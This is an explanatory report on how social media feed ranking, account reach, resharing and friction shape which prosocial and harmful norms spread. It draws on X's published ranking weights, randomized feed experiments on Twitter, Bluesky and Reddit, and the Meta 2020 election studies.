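# How Feed Ranking, Account Reach and Sharing Friction Affect the Spread of Prosocial and Harmful Norms

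## What are the levers, and what does it mean for a norm to spread?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, X (Twitter until 2023), Reddit and TikTok show each user a feed, a stream of other users' posts that software assembles for that person. Facebook's feed has more than 2 billion users, and its owner, Meta, notes that most people have more content waiting than they could browse in one session. The software therefore has to leave most of it out or push it far down. What it puts near the top affects which ways of behaving people see every day and which they rarely see.

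Four design choices account for most of a platform's influence on how norms spread. Ranking is the order in which a feed shows posts. Reach is the number of people who see a post, or an account's posts in general. Resharing is passing somebody else's post on to one's own audience, as a retweet, repost or forwarded message. Friction is any added step, delay, limit or question that makes posting or sharing slightly harder. Researchers often call these choices levers because a company can change them without writing or deleting posts.

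### What a norm is

A norm is a shared sense of how people in a group behave or ought to behave. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues distinguished these two kinds of norm around 1990. A descriptive norm is a belief about what people do, such as the belief that most drivers on a road go a little over the limit. An injunctive norm is a belief about what people approve or disapprove of, such as the belief that drivers there think it shameful to speed past a school. The two often differ, since plenty of people do things they would be embarrassed to defend.

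The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), asked when such beliefs govern behaviour. On her account, a group has a social norm when enough of its members know a rule and prefer to follow it, but only as long as they expect enough other people to follow it and believe that enough other people think they should. These conditions distinguish a norm from a private moral conviction, which a person would keep whatever others did. They also explain why a feed might matter, because people form both expectations largely by watching what others do and what earns them praise or scolding.

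Newcomers to an online community learn helpful and harmful norms in the same way, by seeing what others do and how people react. In some communities, people attach written descriptions to the photos they post so that blind users' screen readers can read them aloud. A newcomer notices that most photos have a description and that someone politely asks for one when it is missing. In other communities, when a stranger posts something foolish, hundreds of people repost it with an insult added. A newcomer there learns that this is how people treat foolish posts, and learns from the likes that the audience enjoys it.

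A norm spreads when more people come to hold these expectations and act on them. A post can go viral without spreading a norm. For example, ten million people can watch a video of somebody's odd behaviour and come away more certain that most people don't behave that way.

Calling the photo descriptions prosocial and the pile-on harmful is a judgement, and many people who join a pile-on believe they are defending decency. Experimenters have to build their judgement into software. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) took its definition of prosocial behaviour from social psychology, as behaviour meant to benefit others and strengthen relationships, and widened it to cover posts with "informative, constructive, pro-democracy, or divide-bridging qualities". Google's classifiers scored posts for compassion, curiosity and reasoning. In one version of the feed, a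 language model estimated whether an average Republican and an average Democrat would both find a post valuable. A team using different classifiers would have promoted different posts. On live platforms, the company usually decides what counts as prosocial or harmful, within whatever rules its government sets.

### How a platform builds a feed

Meta publishes general descriptions of its ranking systems, while X has gone further and published code. Researchers complained in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) that the version X released in January 2026 did little to help anyone understand how the platform works. On 13 August, X added the weights it gives to each kind of reaction, which had been missing. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said in remarks carried by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that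 outsiders could run parts of the system themselves. They still cannot check that X's servers run exactly the published code.

When someone opens Facebook, the system described in Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* first collects posts from the friends, Pages and groups they follow, leaving out posts flagged for breaking the rules. A separate system, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, draws suggestions from a portion of the site's public content. X also combines recent posts from followed accounts with posts that a retrieval model finds elsewhere on the platform. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the August code, put the combined pool at a few thousand posts per request. X removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

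Next, X's model makes about sixty predictions about the viewer for each remaining post, such as the chance that the viewer will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. Prediction takes computing power, so platforms limit it. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model first picks about 1,000 videos, and the system gives a final relevance score only to the top 200.

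The third step turns the predictions into one number. X multiplies each predicted probability $p_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report, gives the August weights. Suppose a user might see two posts. One is a photo with a description, from an account the user follows. The other is a stranger's repost of somebody's foolish remark, with an insult added. The table below uses X's weights and invented probabilities, and it leaves out most of the sixty terms.

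| Predicted reaction | Weight | Photo: chance | Photo: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Sum | | | 0.107 | | 0.224 |
| After the 0.75 discount for strangers | | | 0.107 | | 0.168 |

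The insult ranks above the photo, although this user is less likely to like it and twice as likely to mark it "not interested". The difference comes from replies. Without the reply row, the photo would score higher, 0.057 to 0.018. An angry reply counts as much as a kind one. But the order is easily reversed. If the predicted chance of "not interested" on the insult rose from 2 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, its final score would drop to 0.103, just below the photo's. X also adds 15 to the reply weight for some original posts between users who follow each other. If the photo got that bonus, it would score 0.257, well above the insult.

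X multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that the viewer will take that action. Reports have a weight of −234, but the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like. Without a huge weight, reports would hardly affect a post's ranking. In August, people misread the weight to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct them.

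X applies a last set of rules after the sum. If one author has several posts in the pool, the first keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. X can raise one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place, and it spaces out similar posts. It picks 50 posts, runs its safety checks, and shows 35.

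Platforms often change their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* observed of Twitter's 2023 formula. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release, a like was weighted 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72 around the end of November 2026. With those two values, the insult still outscores the photo, 0.158 to 0.115, but by less than before. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, described models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X had not explained the rollout. An experiment on a platform's algorithm therefore tests only the version running that month.

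### Where the four levers sit

Ranking covers the predictions, the weights and most of the adjustments made after the sum. Engagement ranking means ordering a feed by predicted clicks, likes, comments, shares or viewing time, as the table shows for X. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and needs no predictions.

Reach begins earlier, when the platform gathers candidate posts for each feed. Posts from an account with ten million followers start out as candidates in up to ten million feeds, while an account with forty followers depends on the retrieval model to reach many more people. A platform can also cut reach late in the process. Meta removes posts that it predicts to be objectionable, or ranks them lower, which researchers call demotion. X skips some checks when the viewer follows the author, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*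 counted 26 of these. For example, a post that X labels as probable spam can stay visible to the author's followers while it disappears from recommendations to everyone else. An author can therefore keep getting likes from followers and never learn why new readers stopped coming.

After seeing a post, a user may repost it, which puts it into the candidate pools of that user's followers. Some of them may repost it in turn, and the whole chain from one original post is called a cascade. Friction is applied just before a person acts. Typical forms are a question asking whether the user has read the article, a short delay, or a cap on how many chats can receive a forwarded message.

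On a real platform, the levers affect one another. Copying a link carries the largest positive weight among the common reactions on X, so making sharing harder would eventually change which posts rank high, because the ranking model bases its predictions on what users do. Mick also found a rule that X had written but left switched off. It would cut the score of strangers' posts by 70% when they draw more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, a pattern X calls "negativity". The rule would use resharing as a signal to lower a post's ranking, which would reduce its reach. When a study finds that "removing reshares" had an effect, the cause could therefore be a change in sharing friction, ranking or reach.

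### From what people see to what they do

A lever directly changes only what appears on the screen. The other effects people hope for or fear come later in a chain: what people see, what they come to think is normal, what they post, and what they do offline.

Each link can fail. Someone who sees twice as many insults may attribute them to cranks and bots, and think no worse of people in general. Someone else may decide that pile-ons are now ordinary and still never join one. A person who posts furiously about an election may not vote in it. So researchers can infer little about one link from evidence about the previous one, and need to measure each.

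The experiment by Stray and colleagues re-ordered, added or replaced posts in people's feeds for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. People's feelings towards the opposing party warmed very slightly relative to their feelings about their own, but their beliefs about how much partisans support political violence did not detectably change. Those beliefs are close to a textbook descriptive norm, so the experiment shows that a feed change can shift feelings without a detectable change in a perceived norm.

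### How studies measure the effects

People who turn off feed ranking in their settings differ from other users to begin with, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by having a computer randomly assign each of their 9,386 participants to an altered feed or the platform's normal one. Random assignment spreads age, politics and temperament evenly across large groups, so the feed becomes the most likely explanation for any later difference larger than chance would produce.

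Many of these studies measure affective polarization, the gap between warmth towards one's own political side and warmth towards the other. They usually use a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A Democrat who gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 20 has a gap of 55 degrees. Stray and colleagues reduced the average gap by about 1.5 degrees. They estimate that the gap among Americans has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth.

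Other outcomes use different scales, so researchers convert them to standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a group's answers usually spread around their average. In the same experiment, the full polarization index, which also included questions about social distance, fell by 0.027 SD. That is a tiny change for any one person. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen one without it about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the feeds had no effect.

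Effects that small are hard to see, and this is why a null result, a finding of no detectable difference, means little until one knows the size of the study. For two equal groups of $n$ people each, with the usual statistical threshold and an 80% chance of catching a real effect, the smallest effect that a simple comparison can reliably detect is roughly

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{2/n} \ \text{SD}$$

The smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect is 0.40 SD with 100 people per group and 0.13 SD with 1,000. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 17,400 people per group. Researchers need fewer if they survey the same people before and after and compare the changes, as Stray and colleagues did, because much of the difference between people's political feelings is stable from one month to the next. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.9, about 3,500 per group are enough. Without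 a baseline survey, an experiment with 1,000 people per group would miss a true effect of 0.03 SD about nine times in ten.

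## How does a ranked feed change what people take to be normal?

People judge what is normal largely from the examples they see, and heavy social media users see many of those examples near the top of a feed. These posts are an unrepresentative sample of how people behave, because a small number of users write most of them and the ranking selects those likely to get a reaction. Readers who assume people in general behave like this will misjudge them, often in the same direction as others who read similar feeds.

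### What engagement ranking favours

In early 2023 Twitter offered both a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could compare the two for the same person. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users that February and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts, about twenty each, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

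Milli and colleagues found that the posts Twitter's algorithm picked expressed 0.47 SD more anger than the newest posts. They were also 0.24 SD more partisan and 0.24 SD more hostile to the other political side. Among political posts, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's picks (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). These differences are many times larger than the 0.027 SD change in polarization that Stray and colleagues produced over six months. But Milli and colleagues asked for a reaction straight after each post, so the changes in feeling may not last.

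The same participants said whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Overall, they liked the algorithm's picks very slightly better (by 0.06 SD), but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, even though these participants wanted its political posts less than the chronological feed's.

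Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, mostly because it had fewer posts by the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A reader of that feed would meet less abuse from opponents but would still see allies treating abuse of opponents as ordinary. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, most of the problem went away. But they had only about twenty posts per person, and Twitter's algorithm had chosen half of them.

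For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their values, using a standard list of 19 such as caring, tradition and security. A language model then labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated negatively with their values, at −0.15. The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition and obeying rules, and to hold back posts that expressed caring or dependability. The researchers looked at replies to explain why an algorithm trained on people's behaviour would give them what they say they don't want.

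Users' likes and reposts matched their values. Their replies matched much less closely, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values, apparently because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions in the data, but in the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply carried up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who replies to a post to call it appalling therefore prompts the system to show them more like it. Epstein and colleagues offer this loop as a likely explanation but have not tested it, and their data on individual reactions covered 961 actions by 149 people. The loop also would not explain everything the algorithm promoted in 2023, because Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that it favoured conservative material that year.

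*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment on a similar loop, in which a list of news items re-ordered itself as participants used it. One version ranked items only by clicks and was the same for everyone. Another was personalized and gave a large bonus to items that people highlighted. In the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more often on extreme news from their own side, and centrist news got 15–20% fewer clicks.

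### How much of this is the algorithm?

Unreliable news would get some of its extra engagement even without ranking. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, collected almost 11 million posts linking to news sites on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, LinkedIn and Mastodon, nearly all from January 2024. Fact-checkers, journalists and academics had rated the sites for reliability. The researchers compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, so a big following could not explain the result. Posts linking to the least reliable sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than those linking to the most reliable ones.

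The pattern held on all seven platforms and was especially strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so an algorithm can't be the only cause there. Readers may find reliable news duller, and much of the gap came from weak reactions to a few well-known outlets such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The study is observational, and comparing posts by the same user doesn't remove every difference between them. For example, a person might write a livelier comment above a lurid link than above a Reuters report.

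Mosleh and colleagues also found that users shared far more links to reliable sites than to unreliable ones, so a newcomer counting links would get a better impression of the group than one counting likes. Conservative outlets got more engagement on platforms where most news leaned right, and liberal outlets got more where it leaned left. Someone who posts against a platform's prevailing politics therefore gets less engagement, and other users can see that.

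The wording of a post matters as well as its source. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "hate", was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion. Burton, Cruz and Hahn replied in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* that correlations are easy to find in huge, noisy datasets. To show this, they built an absurd rival model that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet, and it predicted sharing about as well.

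*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a large replication, with its analysis fixed in advance, and a meta-analysis of 27 studies. Each strong word in a post was associated with 15% more shares in the replication and 12% more in the meta-analysis's pooled estimate, which had a plausible range of 6% to 19%. Because the effect multiplies, the pooled estimate implies that a post with three such words would get about 40% more shares than one with none ($1.12^3 \approx 1.40$). Fixing the analysis in advance stops researchers from trying different analyses until one gives the result they want. It can't show that the words cause the sharing, since people also use strong words about events that would have spread anyway.

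Testing whether wording itself affects sharing requires changing the words and keeping the rest of the message the same. Brady and Van Bavel did this in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes*, using five experiments with 2,498 people, and found that moral-emotional wording made people more willing to share political messages. Willingness reported in a survey is weaker evidence than an actual repost. The effect also varies by subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found it strong when people blamed individuals, and weak or even reversed when the topic was how institutions govern.

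Referring to political opponents may increase sharing more than moral-emotional language does. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and politicians. It found that words referring to the other political side were associated with an increase in shares 6.7 times as large as the increase associated with moral-emotional words. This too is a correlation, but there is experimental evidence that hostile posts hold attention. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes the experiment, which used a browser extension to hide toxic posts.

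### Why readers misjudge the crowd

A feed ranks what people post, and most people post very little. Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, says 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. If so, the average user in that group posts about 290 times as many political tweets as the average user outside it.

In an invented group of 100 people, 10 write 97% of the posts. Five of those 10 think it is fine to insult opponents, and so do 9 of the other 90, so the true share is 14%. But the people who approve of insults write about 49% of the posts, so a reader who samples posts instead of people will believe that about half the group approves. This happens even if the reader understands every post correctly and no algorithm ranks the feed. A ranking that favours anger would raise the estimate further.

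In their 2024 review *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Van Bavel compared social media to a funhouse mirror and argued that norms there tend to be more extreme than norms offline (abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*). People who mistake online norms for offline ones end up in pluralistic ignorance, which means that most members of a group are wrong about what most members think. The review draws on other people's studies and does not test whether feeds cause this error.

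The mistake can also begin when people misread a single post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, used software to find people tweeting about contentious American politics in 2020, and messaged them within 15 minutes to ask how outraged they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. Other people, Democrats and Republicans, then read the tweets without names attached and guessed how outraged the writers had felt. In three rounds of the study, their guesses were about 0.6 points too high. Guesses about happiness were about right.

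People who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2) and doesn't show whether the feeds trained them to see anger. The measure of actual outrage is also somewhat uncertain, because the sample includes only people who agreed to answer a stranger's message, and people may play down their anger when a university asks about it.

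The researchers then built two Twitter feeds whose authors had reported the same amount of outrage. One used tweets that readers tended to misread as angrier than they were, and the other used tweets that readers judged more accurately. People who saw the first feed believed the whole network was more outraged. In a further experiment, people shown the first kind of feed also thought that outrage was more acceptable in the network and that the group was more extreme and disliked the other party more. Because the software assigned people to feeds at random, we can conclude that seeing the misread tweets caused people to misjudge the norm.

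People who post also learn norms from the responses they get. In a 2021 study of 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, Brady and colleagues found that people who got more likes and retweets for an outraged post were more likely to express outrage later. Two small experiments with simulated feedback had similar results. Likes made less difference in the most politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, which suggests that people there had learned the norm from what others wrote. Whether this is bad depends on what people are outraged about. In Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*, Brady said that outrage can serve important functions and that it isn't clear we should want less of it.

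People misjudge helpful norms as well. In *Perception and misperception of social corrections*, researchers asked people in Britain and in Arab Gulf countries about challenging posts that go against gender equality and inclusion. People in both places misjudged how others saw the risks and the point of speaking up. Someone who wrongly believes that peers would disapprove may keep quiet, so others see one fewer example of a person speaking up.

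### Testing the ranking itself

None of the misperception studies described so far varied the ranking, but two other projects did, first in a simulation and then on a live platform. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports the simulation, in which 7,295 people took part in four experiments with artificial feeds. Engagement ranking filled the feeds with moral and emotional posts that flattered the reader's political side. Participants then overestimated how common such posts were in the network, and those who overestimated more were more inclined to post that way themselves. This link between overestimating and posting is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the ranking but not the belief.

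In a test of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on different sides of a divide value, participants saw less moral and emotional material and then underestimated how common some of it was. A feed that shows less of this material can also mislead people about what is normal.

Brady and his colleagues ran the live test on Bluesky, a Twitter-like network that lets outsiders build feeds. They recruited 2,000 American partisans for eight weeks around the 2024 election and randomly assigned them to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological one, or a "diversified" one that showed less from very frequent posters, fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones (Northwestern University, *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). The engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological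 one before the election and nearly 80% more after it.

People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also misjudged the injunctive norm, underestimating how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The researchers hadn't expected an error in that direction. Compared with the engagement group, people with the diversified feed judged the norm more accurately and, after the election, said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The diversified feed changed several things at once, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from reducing the reach of the heaviest posters.

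What participants posted, liked and shared did not change significantly. With around 670 people per group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 SD or more, so engagement ranking may have had a small effect on their behaviour. The study was also limited to two months and to Bluesky users, who lean left. Still, the feed noticeably changed what people believed about others while their own behaviour stayed about the same, which fits what sociologists know about how behaviour spreads.

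### Why one example is seldom enough

A rumour, such as news of a bridge closing, can spread through a single contact. Adopting a behaviour is riskier, because a person may look foolish or be the only one doing it, so most people want to see several others do it first. The sociologist Damon Centola calls this kind of spread complex contagion.

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Centola tested whether a behavior spreads further when people hear about it from several contacts. He placed 1,528 volunteers in anonymous online networks, gave each a few "health buddies", and told them whenever a buddy joined a health forum. In some networks the buddies were also connected to one another, so a person was likely to hear about the forum from several of them. In the others the ties were random, which lets news reach distant people quickly but seldom reach anyone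 twice. About 54% of people joined the forum in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random ones.

This matters for feeds because a lever that changes visibility a little can change adoption a lot. Imagine a person with ten contacts who takes up a norm after seeing it in at least three of them. Each contact displays it visibly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The person fails to adopt if none, one or two contacts do so, which gives

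$$P(\text{adopt}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

At $p = 0.3$ the chance of adoption is 0.62. At $p = 0.2$ it is 0.32. A one-third cut in visibility has nearly halved adoption. The effect depends heavily on how many examples the person needs:

| Examples needed | Adoption at $p = 0.3$ | Adoption at $p = 0.2$ | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 27% |
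| 3 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 48% |

The effect of a cut in visibility also depends on the starting point. If $p$ fell from 0.9 to 0.6, also a one-third cut, adoption when three examples are needed would drop only from almost 1 to 0.99. Norms that are already very common can lose a good deal of visibility with little change in adoption.

The gap widens if everyone's choice becomes the next person's evidence. Suppose half of a large group follows the norm and the feed shows 60% of those people doing so, which gives the 0.3 above. If everybody repeatedly looks at the feed and decides again, the share following the norm rises to 62%, then 78%, then 92%. With the same group and starting habits, but a feed that shows only 40% of those who follow the norm, the share falls from half to 32%, then 13%, then 1%. The same arithmetic applies to writing photo descriptions and to joining pile-ons.

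Unlike the hypothetical people in this calculation, real people need different numbers of examples, remember what they saw last month, and don't drop a habit the first week they see too little of it. Their contacts aren't independent either, since an event that makes one friend angry tends to make the others angry too. The model does explain why a video with ten million views may change few habits, since most viewers see one example, from a stranger. It also suggests that an effect on conduct could be tiny for a long time and then become large, which short experiments would often miss.

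### When people can see the rules

Outside the laboratory, people seem to behave like those around them. Alvisi, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *From toxicity to conformity*, analysed more than 500 million Telegram messages from 2015 to 2024 and found that most users were about as toxic as the chat they were in. But people choose their chats, and some topics provoke ruder messages, so this similarity doesn't show that users learned their behaviour from one another.

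J. Nathan Matias, a researcher who runs experiments with online communities, found a way to change the norm on display and leave the subject alone. His study, published in *PNAS* in 2019, covered 2,190 discussions on r/science, a part of Reddit that then had 13 million subscribers. Software chose at random which discussions would open with a posted statement of the community's rules. In discussions with the statement, 70% more newcomers took part, and the share of newcomers' comments that kept to the rules rose by more than 8 percentage points. (The second figure appears as 8% in *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, but a rise of 8 points is larger than that.)

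The rules were placed at random, so they must have caused the difference. It is less certain how. Such a statement usually includes who enforces the rules, so some newcomers may have behaved well because they expected moderators to delete comments that broke them, regardless of what they thought other readers approved of. Matias also concluded that the rules changed who joined. People who had feared harassment may have felt safe enough to comment, and they may have been politer to begin with.

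More newcomers also means more work for moderators. If the share of newcomers' comments that broke the rules fell from 50% to 42%, but the number of newcomers and the number of their comments both rose by 70%, newcomers would post about 43% more rule-breaking comments, even though each newcomer had become less likely to write one.

Reminders in a general feed have done less than the posted rules on r/science. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024), 4,081 people used an imitation social media feed, and some of them first saw one of seven messages. The messages told people what others do or approve of, or asked them to calm down or think of their reputation. None significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts, though the message about what others do increased engagement with relatively harmless ones. Those participants read a sentence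 on entering and then scrolled through posts by strangers, whereas r/science displayed its rules at the top of the discussion people were about to join, and its moderators removed comments that broke them.

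## What happens when the ranking algorithm is switched off or on?

Researchers can test the effects of a ranking algorithm most directly by removing it for some users and leaving it on for others. Researchers did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. People's feeds changed a great deal, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In 2023, another team ran the same test on X and also gave the ranked feed to people who had been using the chronological one. Those people's opinions shifted. The two results seem contradictory, and explaining the difference depends largely on what remains in a feed after the ranking is removed.

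### The 2020 election project

Researchers inside Meta proposed the project to two academics, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who picked 15 more. In August 2020, invitations at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds asked American adults to answer five surveys, share data on their activity and let the researchers track their internet use elsewhere. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Meta advertised one of the Facebook experiments to 14.6 million people, and 193,880 (about 1 in 75) agreed to take part. The changes to their feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December, with election day near the middle.

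People who accept such an invitation tend to be heavy users, so the researchers weighted the results to resemble the platform's users in general, using predicted ideology, number of friends, political pages followed and days active. Weighting can't correct for other differences between the one in 75 people who accepted and those who didn't.

Meta paid for the research. The outside academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the analysis and the writing. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). But the academics never held the raw data on individual users. They checked the code and sometimes watched by screen share while Meta's researchers ran an analysis.

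The project's rapporteur, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attended more than 500 hours of meetings to judge whether Meta was steering the work. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he stood by his published verdict that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but the project was a poor model for others. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". For example, one team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

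Meta also declined to let the academics design new kinds of feed, so the project could test the effects of removing the ranking algorithm but not whether a different one would serve users better.

### Three months of newest-first

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led the chronological-feed experiment, which *Science* published in July 2023. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to either a feed with the newest posts first or Meta's usual ranking. They had predicted that the chronological feed would make people less polarized, less informed about the campaign and less active in politics.

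People spent about 21% less time on the platforms without the ranking. Volunteers with the usual feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the US, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Iyer gives the drop as 73%, but that is how much more time volunteers with the usual feed spent than the average user. Some of the lost time went to rival platforms. Over the study period, people with the chronological feed spent about two more hours on TikTok and nearly six more on YouTube.

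The chronological feed also changed what people saw. In a typical participant's algorithmic Facebook feed, about 26 of every 1,000 posts came from sources that the researchers classed as untrustworthy, and about 32 were uncivil. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports that the chronological feed raised the untrustworthy share by 68.8% and cut the uncivil share by 43%. That makes about 44 untrustworthy and 18 uncivil posts per 1,000. People also spent less time scrolling, so the total number of untrustworthy posts they saw rose by less, perhaps by a third. On Instagram, the untrustworthy share rose by 22%, and incivility did not fall.

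A likely reason for the mixed result is that a chronological feed removes both Meta's demotion of distrusted sources and its preference for posts that provoke reactions, so people see more dubious news but fewer quarrels.

After three months, the two groups did not differ detectably in affective polarization, polarization over issues, political knowledge or turnout, so the prediction about polarization had failed. Stroud and Tucker said they didn't know why, but suggested that three months might be too short, that people had already used these platforms for years, or that people get political information from many other places. Iyer added the paper's own explanation that the participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so the algorithm continued to affect what those friends saw and posted. Wagner thought an election campaign was probably the worst time to look for a fall in polarization.

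Meta was less tentative. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) that the experiments added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Wagner told Hendrix that this went beyond what the papers showed, and that nobody serious had claimed that social media was the only cause. The experiment also measured what happens when long-time users lose the ranking for three months, not what the ranking did to them over the previous decade.

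### What was the comparison group seeing?

During the experiment, Meta also made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the usual feed around the election, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. The *Science* paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that readers would mistake the comparison group's feed for Facebook's normal one and wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

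Their evidence came from a separate Meta dataset that counts views of news links. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by reliability, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than before. Ratings from the company NewsGuard gave similar results.

As a rough estimate, if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and were in force throughout the experiment, Facebook's normal ranking would have shown people about 34 untrustworthy posts per 1,000 without them, instead of 26. The chronological feed's 44 would then be 28% higher than the ranked feed's figure, instead of 69% higher. But only 51 of the experiment's 91 days fell on or after 3 November. If the fall applied only to those days, the ranked feed's figure would be about 30 per 1,000 and the gap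 about 46%. On either assumption, the chronological feed still carried more untrustworthy material, but the gap shrinks by between a third and three-fifths.

These numbers could be inaccurate. The two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that a surge of election stories may have distorted their estimate. The public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each did.

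The objection also applies, though less directly, to the finding about polarization. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the experiment would have been less likely to detect a real difference between the usual ranked feed and the chronological one.

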